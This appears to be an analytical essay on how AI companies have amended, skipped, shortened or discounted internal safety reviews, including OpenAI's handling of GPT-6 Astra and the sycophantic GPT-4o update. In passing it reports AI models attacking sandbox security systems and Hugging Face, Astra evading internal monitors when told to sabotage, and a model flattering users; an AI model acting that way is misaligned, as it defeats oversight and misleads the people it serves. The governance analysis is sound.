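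### The Critical cyber level and GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. The examples in the framework's appendix cover only High models. For Critical models, OpenAI wrote in each category that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

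The rule is strict about what must stop, but OpenAI can end the halt by specifying a standard. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or say who approved it. AI Lab Watch noted that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The rule first mattered on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, monitors that could interrupt risky activity, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls and let the rest continue.

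Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security standard, but many other workloads remained paused. Monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggested that the most important question was whether the next version of the Preparedness Framework would make the emergency safeguards permanent.

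OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company declined to say when it would release the model. The model came out two days later, so outsiders had very little time to compare the designation with the rules before the launch.

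According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient" for the launch. Leadership thus judged that the requirement for sufficient safeguards had been met and did not claim a power to waive it. The wording suggests that the SAG agreed, but it would also be accurate if the SAG had recommended waiting.

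There was evidence on both sides of that judgement. OpenAI gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. These results could reasonably have led an expert to advise against release and an executive to disagree.

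**The halt.** It is harder to show that OpenAI followed the rule on development. In August, the company knew only that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes having treated models as over a threshold in that situation, out of caution. By its own practice, then, it should have treated Astra as Critical from 7 August, which weakens the possible defence that the rule did not yet apply.

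A better defence is that OpenAI specified the Critical standard almost immediately. If the controls it announced on 7 August were that standard, only work that did not meet them had to stop, and that is what happened.

OpenAI's later posts make this doubtful. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that over the previous weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, which leaves open when it finished defining them. In September it said it had held back some larger runs for longer while it established higher standards for their training environment. If the standard was incomplete on 7 August, the rule required all further development of Astra to stop, including the small runs that continued. The two-week pause doesn't show that OpenAI complied. OpenAI said the pause covered only "certain" training and dated it to the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack in July, so it may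 have ended before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI therefore seems to have departed from the ordinary meaning of "halt further development", unless it already had a complete Critical standard on 7 August. A dated copy of the standard, naming its approver, would show whether it did. OpenAI did not amend the rule first. It had expected to publish an update by then, but that was only a forecast, so missing the date was not a breach.

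A partial pause may still have been safer, because a total halt could have delayed the work needed to lift it. Engineers can't easily test safeguards for a model they aren't allowed to run, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. That is a good argument for a better rule, and OpenAI could have made it publicly in August by replacing the halt with a list of the work that could continue and the controls required for that work.

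California may have little power to enforce the halt, because it appears in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and not in its Frontier Governance Framework. In the latter, OpenAI says only that a model may be approved for continued development if its residual risk is acceptable. The state would have to show either that the Preparedness Framework also binds OpenAI under SB 53 or that the company made misleading statements about following it.

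### Amending a rule instead of waiving it

Unlike a waiver, which excuses one model and may never become public, an amendment changes a requirement for every later model, and critics can read it and object. But a company can get the same result as a waiver by amending its framework the day before a launch. OpenAI's chief executive cannot waive a requirement of the Preparedness Framework, but can have it changed after the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, even if the chief executive rejects that recommendation.

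The Frontier Governance Framework has a more elaborate procedure. Several OpenAI officers can propose changes, including the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the SSC and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may mean less than approval. OpenAI must then publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the same deadline that SB 53 sets. A developer could therefore weaken a requirement, release a model under the new version the next day and explain the change four weeks later, all without breaking its framework. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to publish an amendment before they release any model that relies on it.

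Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave up a much larger commitment by amending its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

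That argument is strongest when a rival is close behind and would not pause too. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is in a close race. Anthropic's exception removes the promise then, and Anthropic itself judges how close the race is. OpenAI's provision on competitors is narrower because it depends on what a rival has already released, not on how close the race is.

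Anthropic at least changed its rule in public, so its employees, customers and regulators knew the old pledge no longer applied and could hold the company to the new one. Making the change openly did not justify weakening the pledge, and they could still reject the company's reasons for it.

OpenAI had a similar opportunity to replace the halt rule before it released Astra. It announced 16 days before the release that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. If it had published a new halt rule in that time, outsiders could have debated whether that rule was safe enough. Instead, they have had to work out from a series of posts whether OpenAI followed the existing rule.

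## Skipping a review, moving it or changing its findings

An executive who can't waive or amend a requirement can still avoid it if nobody applies it to her model. She can release the model before the reviewers have seen it, or tell colleagues that it doesn't need a review. If the reviewers have already objected, a manager can change their report before it reaches the people who decide. (Cutting testing time can have a similar effect, but the company can still say it held a review.) Journalists and former employees have described a case of each kind from 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were competing to launch chatbots. Important facts in all three cases are still disputed.

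### Skipping the review: Bing in India

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, and the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. In a later account of its safety policies, Microsoft said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one would need a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means use in a product such as Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft said the board's processes began in 2021, before any law required them, and that the companies had used them on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

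Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024, alleged that Microsoft had ignored the safety board. He told The New York Times (in a June 2024 article republished by the NZ Herald) that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

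Microsoft had first commented on the India tests in February 2023, after a journalist published a disturbing conversation with the new Bing, whose code name was Sydney. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". In March, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks. In June 2024 Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, answered Kokotajlo directly, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

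These statements are consistent with each other, but only Shaw's contradicts Kokotajlo. The February 2023 statement describes the models Microsoft used when the tests began in 2020 but does not specify what Bing was running on two years later.

There is independent evidence that users in India had bad experiences. Fortune (2023) reported in February that a user named Gupta had used an earlier version of the chatbot months before the public launch. It told Gupta that complaining was useless because nobody would listen. The report fits Kokotajlo's account of how the board found out, but it doesn't show which model was involved, since an older one could have behaved just as badly.

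Kokotajlo's own evidence was second-hand. He was prepared to forfeit equity worth about $1.7 million rather than sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, which suggests he was sincere, but he could still have been repeating a mistaken rumour. When the article came out, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied the claim.

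Later reporting has supported Kokotajlo. In 2026, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* treated the deployment of GPT-4 in India as a fact and listed it among the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days in November 2023. Windows Central also reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 there, and that Altman had been with the directors without mentioning it. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. The journalists may all be relying on the same few people, but Kokotajlo was probably right about the model.

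Which rules applied is less clear. Shaw referred to a "predecessor" of the safety board in early 2023, although Microsoft dates the joint board's processes to 2021. If a different body was reviewing models in 2022, it may have had different rules, which may have treated a limited test differently from a release.

Kokotajlo and Shaw could also both be partly right. Microsoft may have tested GPT-4 in India without approval and then obtained approval before the public launch. In that case, it delayed the review. The company could truthfully say that the model had passed a review before launch, although the first members of the public to use the model did so before that review. If the India test counts as a deployment, this would break Microsoft's published rule, which requires a review before the first deployment.

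A small early trial may well reveal faults that expert reviewers miss, which is a reasonable argument for running one. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said of the Sydney conversation that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But the safety board could have approved a small trial with conditions, such as a limit on the number of users and a named person to read complaints. The trial in India also seems to have revealed the fault months earlier, in Gupta's conversation, and Microsoft still launched the product with a similar fault.

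On Kokotajlo's account, the case fails on at least two of the four questions set out earlier, because the review was missing when the test began and the safety board heard of the test too late to prevent it. No public record shows who decided to go ahead, or whether that person had authority to do so without the board. On Shaw's account, Microsoft didn't need the joint board's approval in India, and got that approval when it was needed. The date of the approval and a log of which model answered users in India would largely settle which account is correct.

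The joint board's present role is unclear. OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and under its 2025 framework the SAG reviews the company's models.

### Declaring the review unnecessary: GPT-4 Turbo

When a rule requires review only for models above a threshold, someone has to decide which models are exempt. An executive who wants to avoid a review can claim that her model is exempt.

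The best evidence that this happened at OpenAI comes from a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI who later founded a rival company. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the court heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that, according to Murati, Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

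Harrison Dupré doesn't say which model they were discussing. According to the California local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati and Molo were probably describing the same episode, but her testimony is much stronger evidence because she gave a sworn account of what Altman had told her. Molo was presenting his client's case in questions to an expert on nonprofit boards. The expert replied that no board could accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, so his answer doesn't help to establish them.

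Murati's reported testimony also proves less than Molo claimed. Even if Altman told her that the model could skip the board, she might have checked with the lawyers and sent it for review anyway.

Altman's answer on this point is hard to find in coverage of the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported his testimony that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination, citing Murati and other former colleagues. OpenAI's lawyers got a witness to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's company did. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether Altman misinformed Murati.

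Altman may have had an innocent explanation. A lawyer might have told him something narrower, for example that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft didn't require a review, and he might have taken this as permission to skip it. Murati could say that his statement was false, but she couldn't know what he believed when he made it. She now runs a competing AI company, which may give her a reason to be unkind, but she was testifying under penalty of perjury. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* reports that she accused him in her testimony of telling different people opposite things, but also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

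The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle whether Murati was right. Jurors could have believed everything she said about the safety board and still rejected Musk's claims, which concerned OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit purpose.

If Murati's account is accurate, Altman made the decision harder to challenge by citing the lawyers. If he had said that he personally wanted to skip the review, she could have argued with him about the risk. A claim that the lawyers had cleared the model would have left her to dispute a legal opinion she may never have seen. It would also have made the lawyers appear responsible for a decision they may not have known about.

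The lawyers might not have been the right people to ask anyway. They could interpret the rule on which models needed a review, but Microsoft's thresholds were based on capability, and engineers would have had to determine whether GPT-4 Turbo had crossed one. Even if the lawyers had cleared the model, a required review would still have been missed if they had relied on a wrong assumption about it.

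An exemption can be correct. A cheaper version of a model that the board has already reviewed may add no new danger, and a board that examines every small change has less time for the important ones. But someone other than the executive who wants the launch should decide doubtful cases. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the SAG now has the final say on them, which is an improvement but works only if the group hears about the launch.

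The answers to the four questions depend on facts that the testimony leaves open. If OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review its rules required, the review was incomplete, and the lawyers' clearance could not have authorised the release if they never gave it. A written request to the lawyers, with their reply, would show whether Altman misreported their advice. It is also unclear whether Murati had the power to stop the launch and whether she learned before the launch that the claim was false.

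Journalists covering Altman's dismissal have reported a similar allegation, that he told OpenAI's directors the safety board had approved several new features when it had not approved all of them. This allegation deserves less weight than Murati's sworn answer, but if true, it is more serious. The directors supervised Altman, and his assurance would have given them less reason to ask for proof, whereas Murati worked alongside the lawyers and could ask them what they had said.

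### Changing the findings: Google's Bard

In early 2023, when Google was preparing to launch Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, Jen Gennai led the Responsible Innovation team, which assessed the risks of new AI products. Bloomberg investigated the launch that spring, and the AI Incident Database holds a copy of its article. According to Bloomberg, Google scored products in several categories to measure whether they were ready for the public. A product had to score 100 per cent on child safety, but Gennai told colleagues at a meeting that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

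That advice lowered the pass mark, but it didn't change any findings. Everyone at the meeting could hear Gennai's proposal and object to it, and the reviewers would still report the score they had measured. The later allegation is more serious. Bloomberg reported that in March she overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had found that Bard wasn't ready. Other press reports said that she had edited the reviewers' document and that their recommendation to wait was no longer in it.

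Gennai acknowledged changing the report and said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks and harms that the reviewers had left out. According to 9to5Google, she also said the decision to launch was not hers alone. In response to wider complaints that it had sidelined its ethics staff, Google said it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles.

Journalists used both "overruled" and "edited" for what Gennai did, and whether this was a bypass depends on which word is accurate. If she sent the reviewers' evaluation to senior leaders intact, with a note explaining why she disagreed, she was at most overruling her team. If she removed the recommendation, the leaders received a document that seemed to come from the reviewers but no longer contained their advice. Her explanation covers the changes to the assumptions and the list of risks. It doesn't give a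 reason for removing the recommendation, and a longer list of risks would, if anything, strengthen the case for waiting.

A manager who disagrees with a review may be right. Suppose two reviewers find that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one answer out of ten, and they recommend a three-month delay. Their manager discovers that they tested an old version and believes the true rate is one in fifty. If she attaches a note with her figure and her reasons, the executive who decides sees both estimates and can order another test. If she instead replaces the figure and deletes the recommendation, the executive sees only her estimate and has no reason to question it.

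Writing her view in the reviewers' name also means that nobody checks her correction. The reviewers know the tests best and are the most likely to notice if she has misunderstood which version they used.

The strongest argument in Gennai's defense is that managers routinely edit their teams' reports. Senior leaders don't want to see every draft and disagreement, and the head of a team is usually responsible for what it sends out. At OpenAI, the SAG's chair can decide the group's recommendation even when most members disagree. It is unclear whether Google's rules gave Gennai the same power. If they did, the recommendation was hers to make, and the reviewers had only advised her.

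But even a manager with that power should not present her conclusion as the reviewers' own. She can correct a mistake in their report if they agree. If they don't, she can sign her own recommendation and attach theirs. This would add perhaps a page to what the leaders have to read.

Google's leaders may have known about the objection anyway. In February, an employee had used an internal message group to urge the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the post. Google's chief lawyer, Kent Walker, had also met research and safety executives who were worried about the technology. But a leader could know that many employees disliked a product without knowing that its assigned reviewers had recommended waiting, and could reasonably assume that the review had dealt with the complaints.

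In its October 2023 response to the UK's AI safety summit, Google DeepMind (2023) has since referred to a more senior body, a Responsible AI Council with an oversight role. Such a council would prevent a repeat of what the press reported about Bard only if it received the reviewers' findings in their own words.

### Who loses the objection

The table shows how each case would fare if the main allegation were true.

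| Case | Review complete? | Authority? | Recorded at the time? | Someone able to reverse it knew in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India | No, not before the first users | None known for going ahead without the board | No public record | No, the board learned from complaints |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No, if OpenAI released it unreviewed | Not from the lawyers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bard | Yes, but its findings were altered | To disagree, yes; to remove the advice, unclear | The edited report was; her reasons may not have been | Only if leaders learned of the original advice |

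An executive who overrules a safety group knows what it objected to, and the people above her can ask to see the objection. When a review is bypassed, there may be no objection for them to see. Reviewers who are never shown the model can't form one, and if a manager rewrites their report, their objection may never reach the person who decides.

A chief executive who bypasses a safety board may already know what it would tell him, and that may be why he bypasses it. His directors don't test models or attend launch meetings, so they depend on a written objection, or at least on an honest answer about whether a review took place. A bypass can therefore lead the only people who could stop him to believe that nobody objected.

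## Shortening a review or discounting its warnings

A company can hold every review it promised, without altering the findings, and still launch a model on too little evidence. The reviewers may have had five days for work that needed twenty, or they may have sensed a problem but not recommended a delay, leaving the executive with no formal objection to answer. Such cases fall between an overrule and a bypass, and the people involved often give opposite accounts of them.

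### When a shorter review is legitimate

A shorter review can include just as much testing. Suppose a review took six weeks because staff entered 4,000 questions into the model and graded every answer by hand. If software now does the same work overnight, the review can end weeks earlier and produce the same evidence.

OpenAI makes a similar case in the Preparedness Framework. It wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, that it was releasing better models more often as a result, and that its testing had to keep up. It therefore relies on automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", and checks them with periodic deep dives. The argument depends on the deep dives because an automated test measures a proxy for a dangerous ability, such as written answers about laboratory problems, and the deep dives show whether the proxy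 is still a good one. Without recent deep dives, a company would have little reason to trust its quick results.

Companies can also save time by reusing earlier work. OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it has already built and stress-tested. When it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it had to run expensive experiments to find out whether someone could retrain the model to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In a post on external testing, OpenAI said it asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results instead of running similar experiments themselves. That process still took several weeks.

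A launch date fixed before the tests is a different matter. The reviewers have to fit their work into the days that remain, and if one test runs late they must drop or rush another. To an outsider, the result looks the same as a review that automation has made faster. Four conditions help to separate the two:

- The company set a minimum scope for the review before it fixed the date.
- The reviewers could report that they had too little time, and their report reached the person deciding on release.
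- A named person with authority approved the cut.
- The company disclosed what it had left out.

A review's minimum scope should list the required tests and the questions they must answer, rather than a number of days. A fast automated review easily meets this requirement because the software still completes every item on the list. If a company writes the list after the review, it can include only the tests it had time for.

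Outside reviewers have disclosed when they had little time to test a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR's statement that it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. METR expected that more effort would get better performance from the model, so readers knew to treat its results as a minimum. METR found no greater ability in the earlier o1-preview than in the best public model it had evaluated, but added that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. An employee may find it harder to be this frank about a deadline set by her own managers.

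The approval condition addresses cuts that nobody consciously makes. If the product team sets a launch date without asking how long the tests take, the review gets shortened to fit the date and nobody is responsible. Someone who has to sign for the cut has a reason to find out what it removes.

OpenAI came close to full disclosure with gpt-oss. According to METR (2025), the company told METR which of its 17 recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI also stated in the model's published documentation that it had adopted 9 of them. METR believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. One of these was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which the model had not exceeded the baseline. The result could therefore affect whether OpenAI rated the model High. If publishing every omission might show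 attackers where to look, a company could give the full list to its board or a regulator and publish a summary.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, on a date its leaders had chosen in advance, and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. According to a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, the launch was the company's first big chance to apply its preparedness rules, which it has since revised. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers fitted the tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

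A representative of the preparedness team agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete them. His team had rehearsed for several weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, and had booked human evaluators in different cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features while safety work continued.

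The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. None of the critics in the article named a test that OpenAI had omitted. Many employees expected the model to pass, and the party is weak evidence of anything worse than that confidence. If OpenAI's minimum scope required only running the tests, the company may well have met it.

The stronger criticism is that the schedule left too little time to think about the results. The preparedness team had warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse them. Paying for more evaluators can shorten the testing, but the SAG's members still have to read the findings, question odd ones and perhaps ask for another experiment. If they receive the results on Friday and the launch is on Monday, they can't realistically request a two-week study. A review's minimum scope should therefore include time for the advisory body to analyse the results and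 follow up on them.

OpenAI did have a sensible fallback. In April, the representative had discussed the tight schedule with company leaders, including Mira Murati, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This reduced the pressure to pass the new version, because a bad result would not have cancelled the launch. But it protected the public only from dangers that the testers could find in a week, and as he described it, the plan didn't provide for inconclusive results.

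The reviewers' concern about time thus reached senior leaders, and OpenAI at least partly meets that condition. The article doesn't name anyone who approved the one-week limit, and the public learned of the limit from anonymous employees. The case looks like a real review that OpenAI shortened to meet a deadline. It would have been closer to a bypass if the company had dropped a required test or given the SAG no usable time. The representative said the team had since decided, "Let's not do it again," and Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

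### From months to days

Less than a year later, on 10 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing periods had become much shorter. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some evaluators now had less than a week. The word "reckless" in its title came from a current tester.

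OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it still tested models for catastrophic risks.

Automation is a good way to speed up tests that already exist. It is less convincing as a way to find dangers nobody has thought to test for, which people discover by experimenting with a model and following up on surprises. One person who worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Suppose that testers take 60 days on average to find a hidden danger, with the same chance each day until they find it. They would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it in six months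 but only an 11 per cent chance in one week. To have a 95 per cent chance in a week, they would have to search about 26 times as fast. Software can probably work that fast when it repeats known attacks, but it is much less clear that it can when the testers don't yet know what they are looking for.

OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse by fine-tuning its models (training them further on chosen material) to see how dangerous they could become. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the omission, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. OpenAI answered that no standard required such tests and that it documented its methods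 openly. But only a reader who knew of the original commitment would notice that a result was missing. To meet the disclosure condition, OpenAI should have said that it had not fine-tuned the newer models and explained why.

OpenAI also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while the company said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Testing a checkpoint is a legitimate way to save time if later changes don't affect the result, but someone has to confirm that they don't.

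OpenAI published its case for scalable evaluations in the new Preparedness Framework on 15 April, five days after the newspaper's report. The next day it released o3, the first model launched under that framework. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the SAG had reviewed the results and found that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any category. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had settled the scope of its tests before choosing the launch date.

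Cooperation with outside reviewers seems to have improved that summer. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A company can make short reviews more useful by telling reviewers things they would otherwise need weeks to work out.

### The GPT-4o update that pleased its testers

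On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A week later the company published an unusually candid account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had reviewed the update. Automated tests of its skills and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users who try the new version with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems.

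OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time with each new model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because of these impressions alone. It launched the update, citing positive reactions from users who had tried it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

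The good A/B results were weaker evidence than they appeared. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A model trained to please users will do well in tests that measure whether users are pleased, so the A/B tests could not show whether it pleased them in a harmful way.

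Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10 to 25 per cent. If 90 per cent of faulty updates and 95 per cent of sound ones do well in A/B tests, a good result lowers that chance only from 25 to 24 per cent. The company would learn far more from the testers' vague impression than from its users' approval.

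The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests "overrule" the testers' vibe checks. But people at OpenAI chose to give those measurements more weight, so if anyone overruled the testers, it was the people who approved the launch. They knew that experts had doubts and went ahead for reasons they could state, much as an executive does when she overrules a safety group.

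But the people who approved the launch had no formal objection to overrule. In OpenAI's account, the testers reported an impression and never recommended against release. The company treated their reports as "subjective flags" to weigh alongside many other signals. Nobody had to explain in writing why the testers were wrong or ask them what further test would settle the matter. The SAG did not provide a second check, because sycophancy isn't among the risks tracked under the Preparedness Framework. The approvers could therefore discount expert advice without thinking of themselves as overruling anyone.

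OpenAI's decision to launch despite some testers' unease is defensible. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. He wrote that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky and that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check. If any tester's unease could stop a launch, the company would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers what they wanted to check and how long they needed. Several days of work on a test for flattery might have been enough, and the update was not urgent.

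After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block one, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. Volunteers would try some models before general release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it said it would now announce even small updates and list their known limitations. These measures give informal warnings more force, but OpenAI didn't say who would approve a model's behaviour, so a tester still might not know whom to persuade.

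### The email warnings of 2026

Executives may receive a specific written warning and still not address it properly. In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to the article's text, as republished by DT Next, the employees worried that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

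The newspaper saw the messages, which are better evidence than recollection alone, but it quoted none of them at length, and its sources may have chosen which ones to show. It also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Two employees described a longer pattern of the company dismissing questions about testing or acting on them too slowly. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced internal concerns about security practices to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Those earlier concerns may have been about the company's own systems rather than the monitoring of models.

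OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, took reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development while it strengthened its research and testing. In the quoted statements, he didn't dispute the email exchange or explain the executives' reply.

OpenAI's later actions suggest that the employees had a point. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had used its two-week training pause partly to expand the coverage of its monitoring systems. This suggests that the monitoring had gaps, though it doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The company also changed its position on deadlines. In the emails, the release date had determined how much protection the tests received, but Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president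 of research and safety, later said that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

### Whether an email can accept a risk

An email can record an acceptance of risk, provided the reply contains a decision about the risk. It has a date, names the people involved, and preserves the warning in the words of the person who gave it.

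Suppose an engineer warns that nobody is watching the test agents at night. One executive replies only that the tests must finish by Friday. He may have thought the danger small or not thought about it at all, and his email doesn't show which. Another executive replies that she has read the warning and accepts the gap for four nights because the agents have no internet access. Her email shows which risk she considered and why she found it tolerable. The reply that The New York Times described resembles the first executive's, although the full messages may contain more.

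The person replying also needs authority to accept the risk. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The newspaper did not report who answered the emails. If Brockman or Stuckey did, and Altman had not designated him to accept residual risk under the Preparedness Framework, even a carefully reasoned email might not have been enough.

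Even an executive with that authority would have needed a waiver if the framework required the missing protection. The rule on misalignment safeguards, which was at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, may have applied here, because OpenAI lists agent monitoring as one possible safeguard. The article doesn't identify the models or describe their other safeguards, so it's unclear whether the rule applied.

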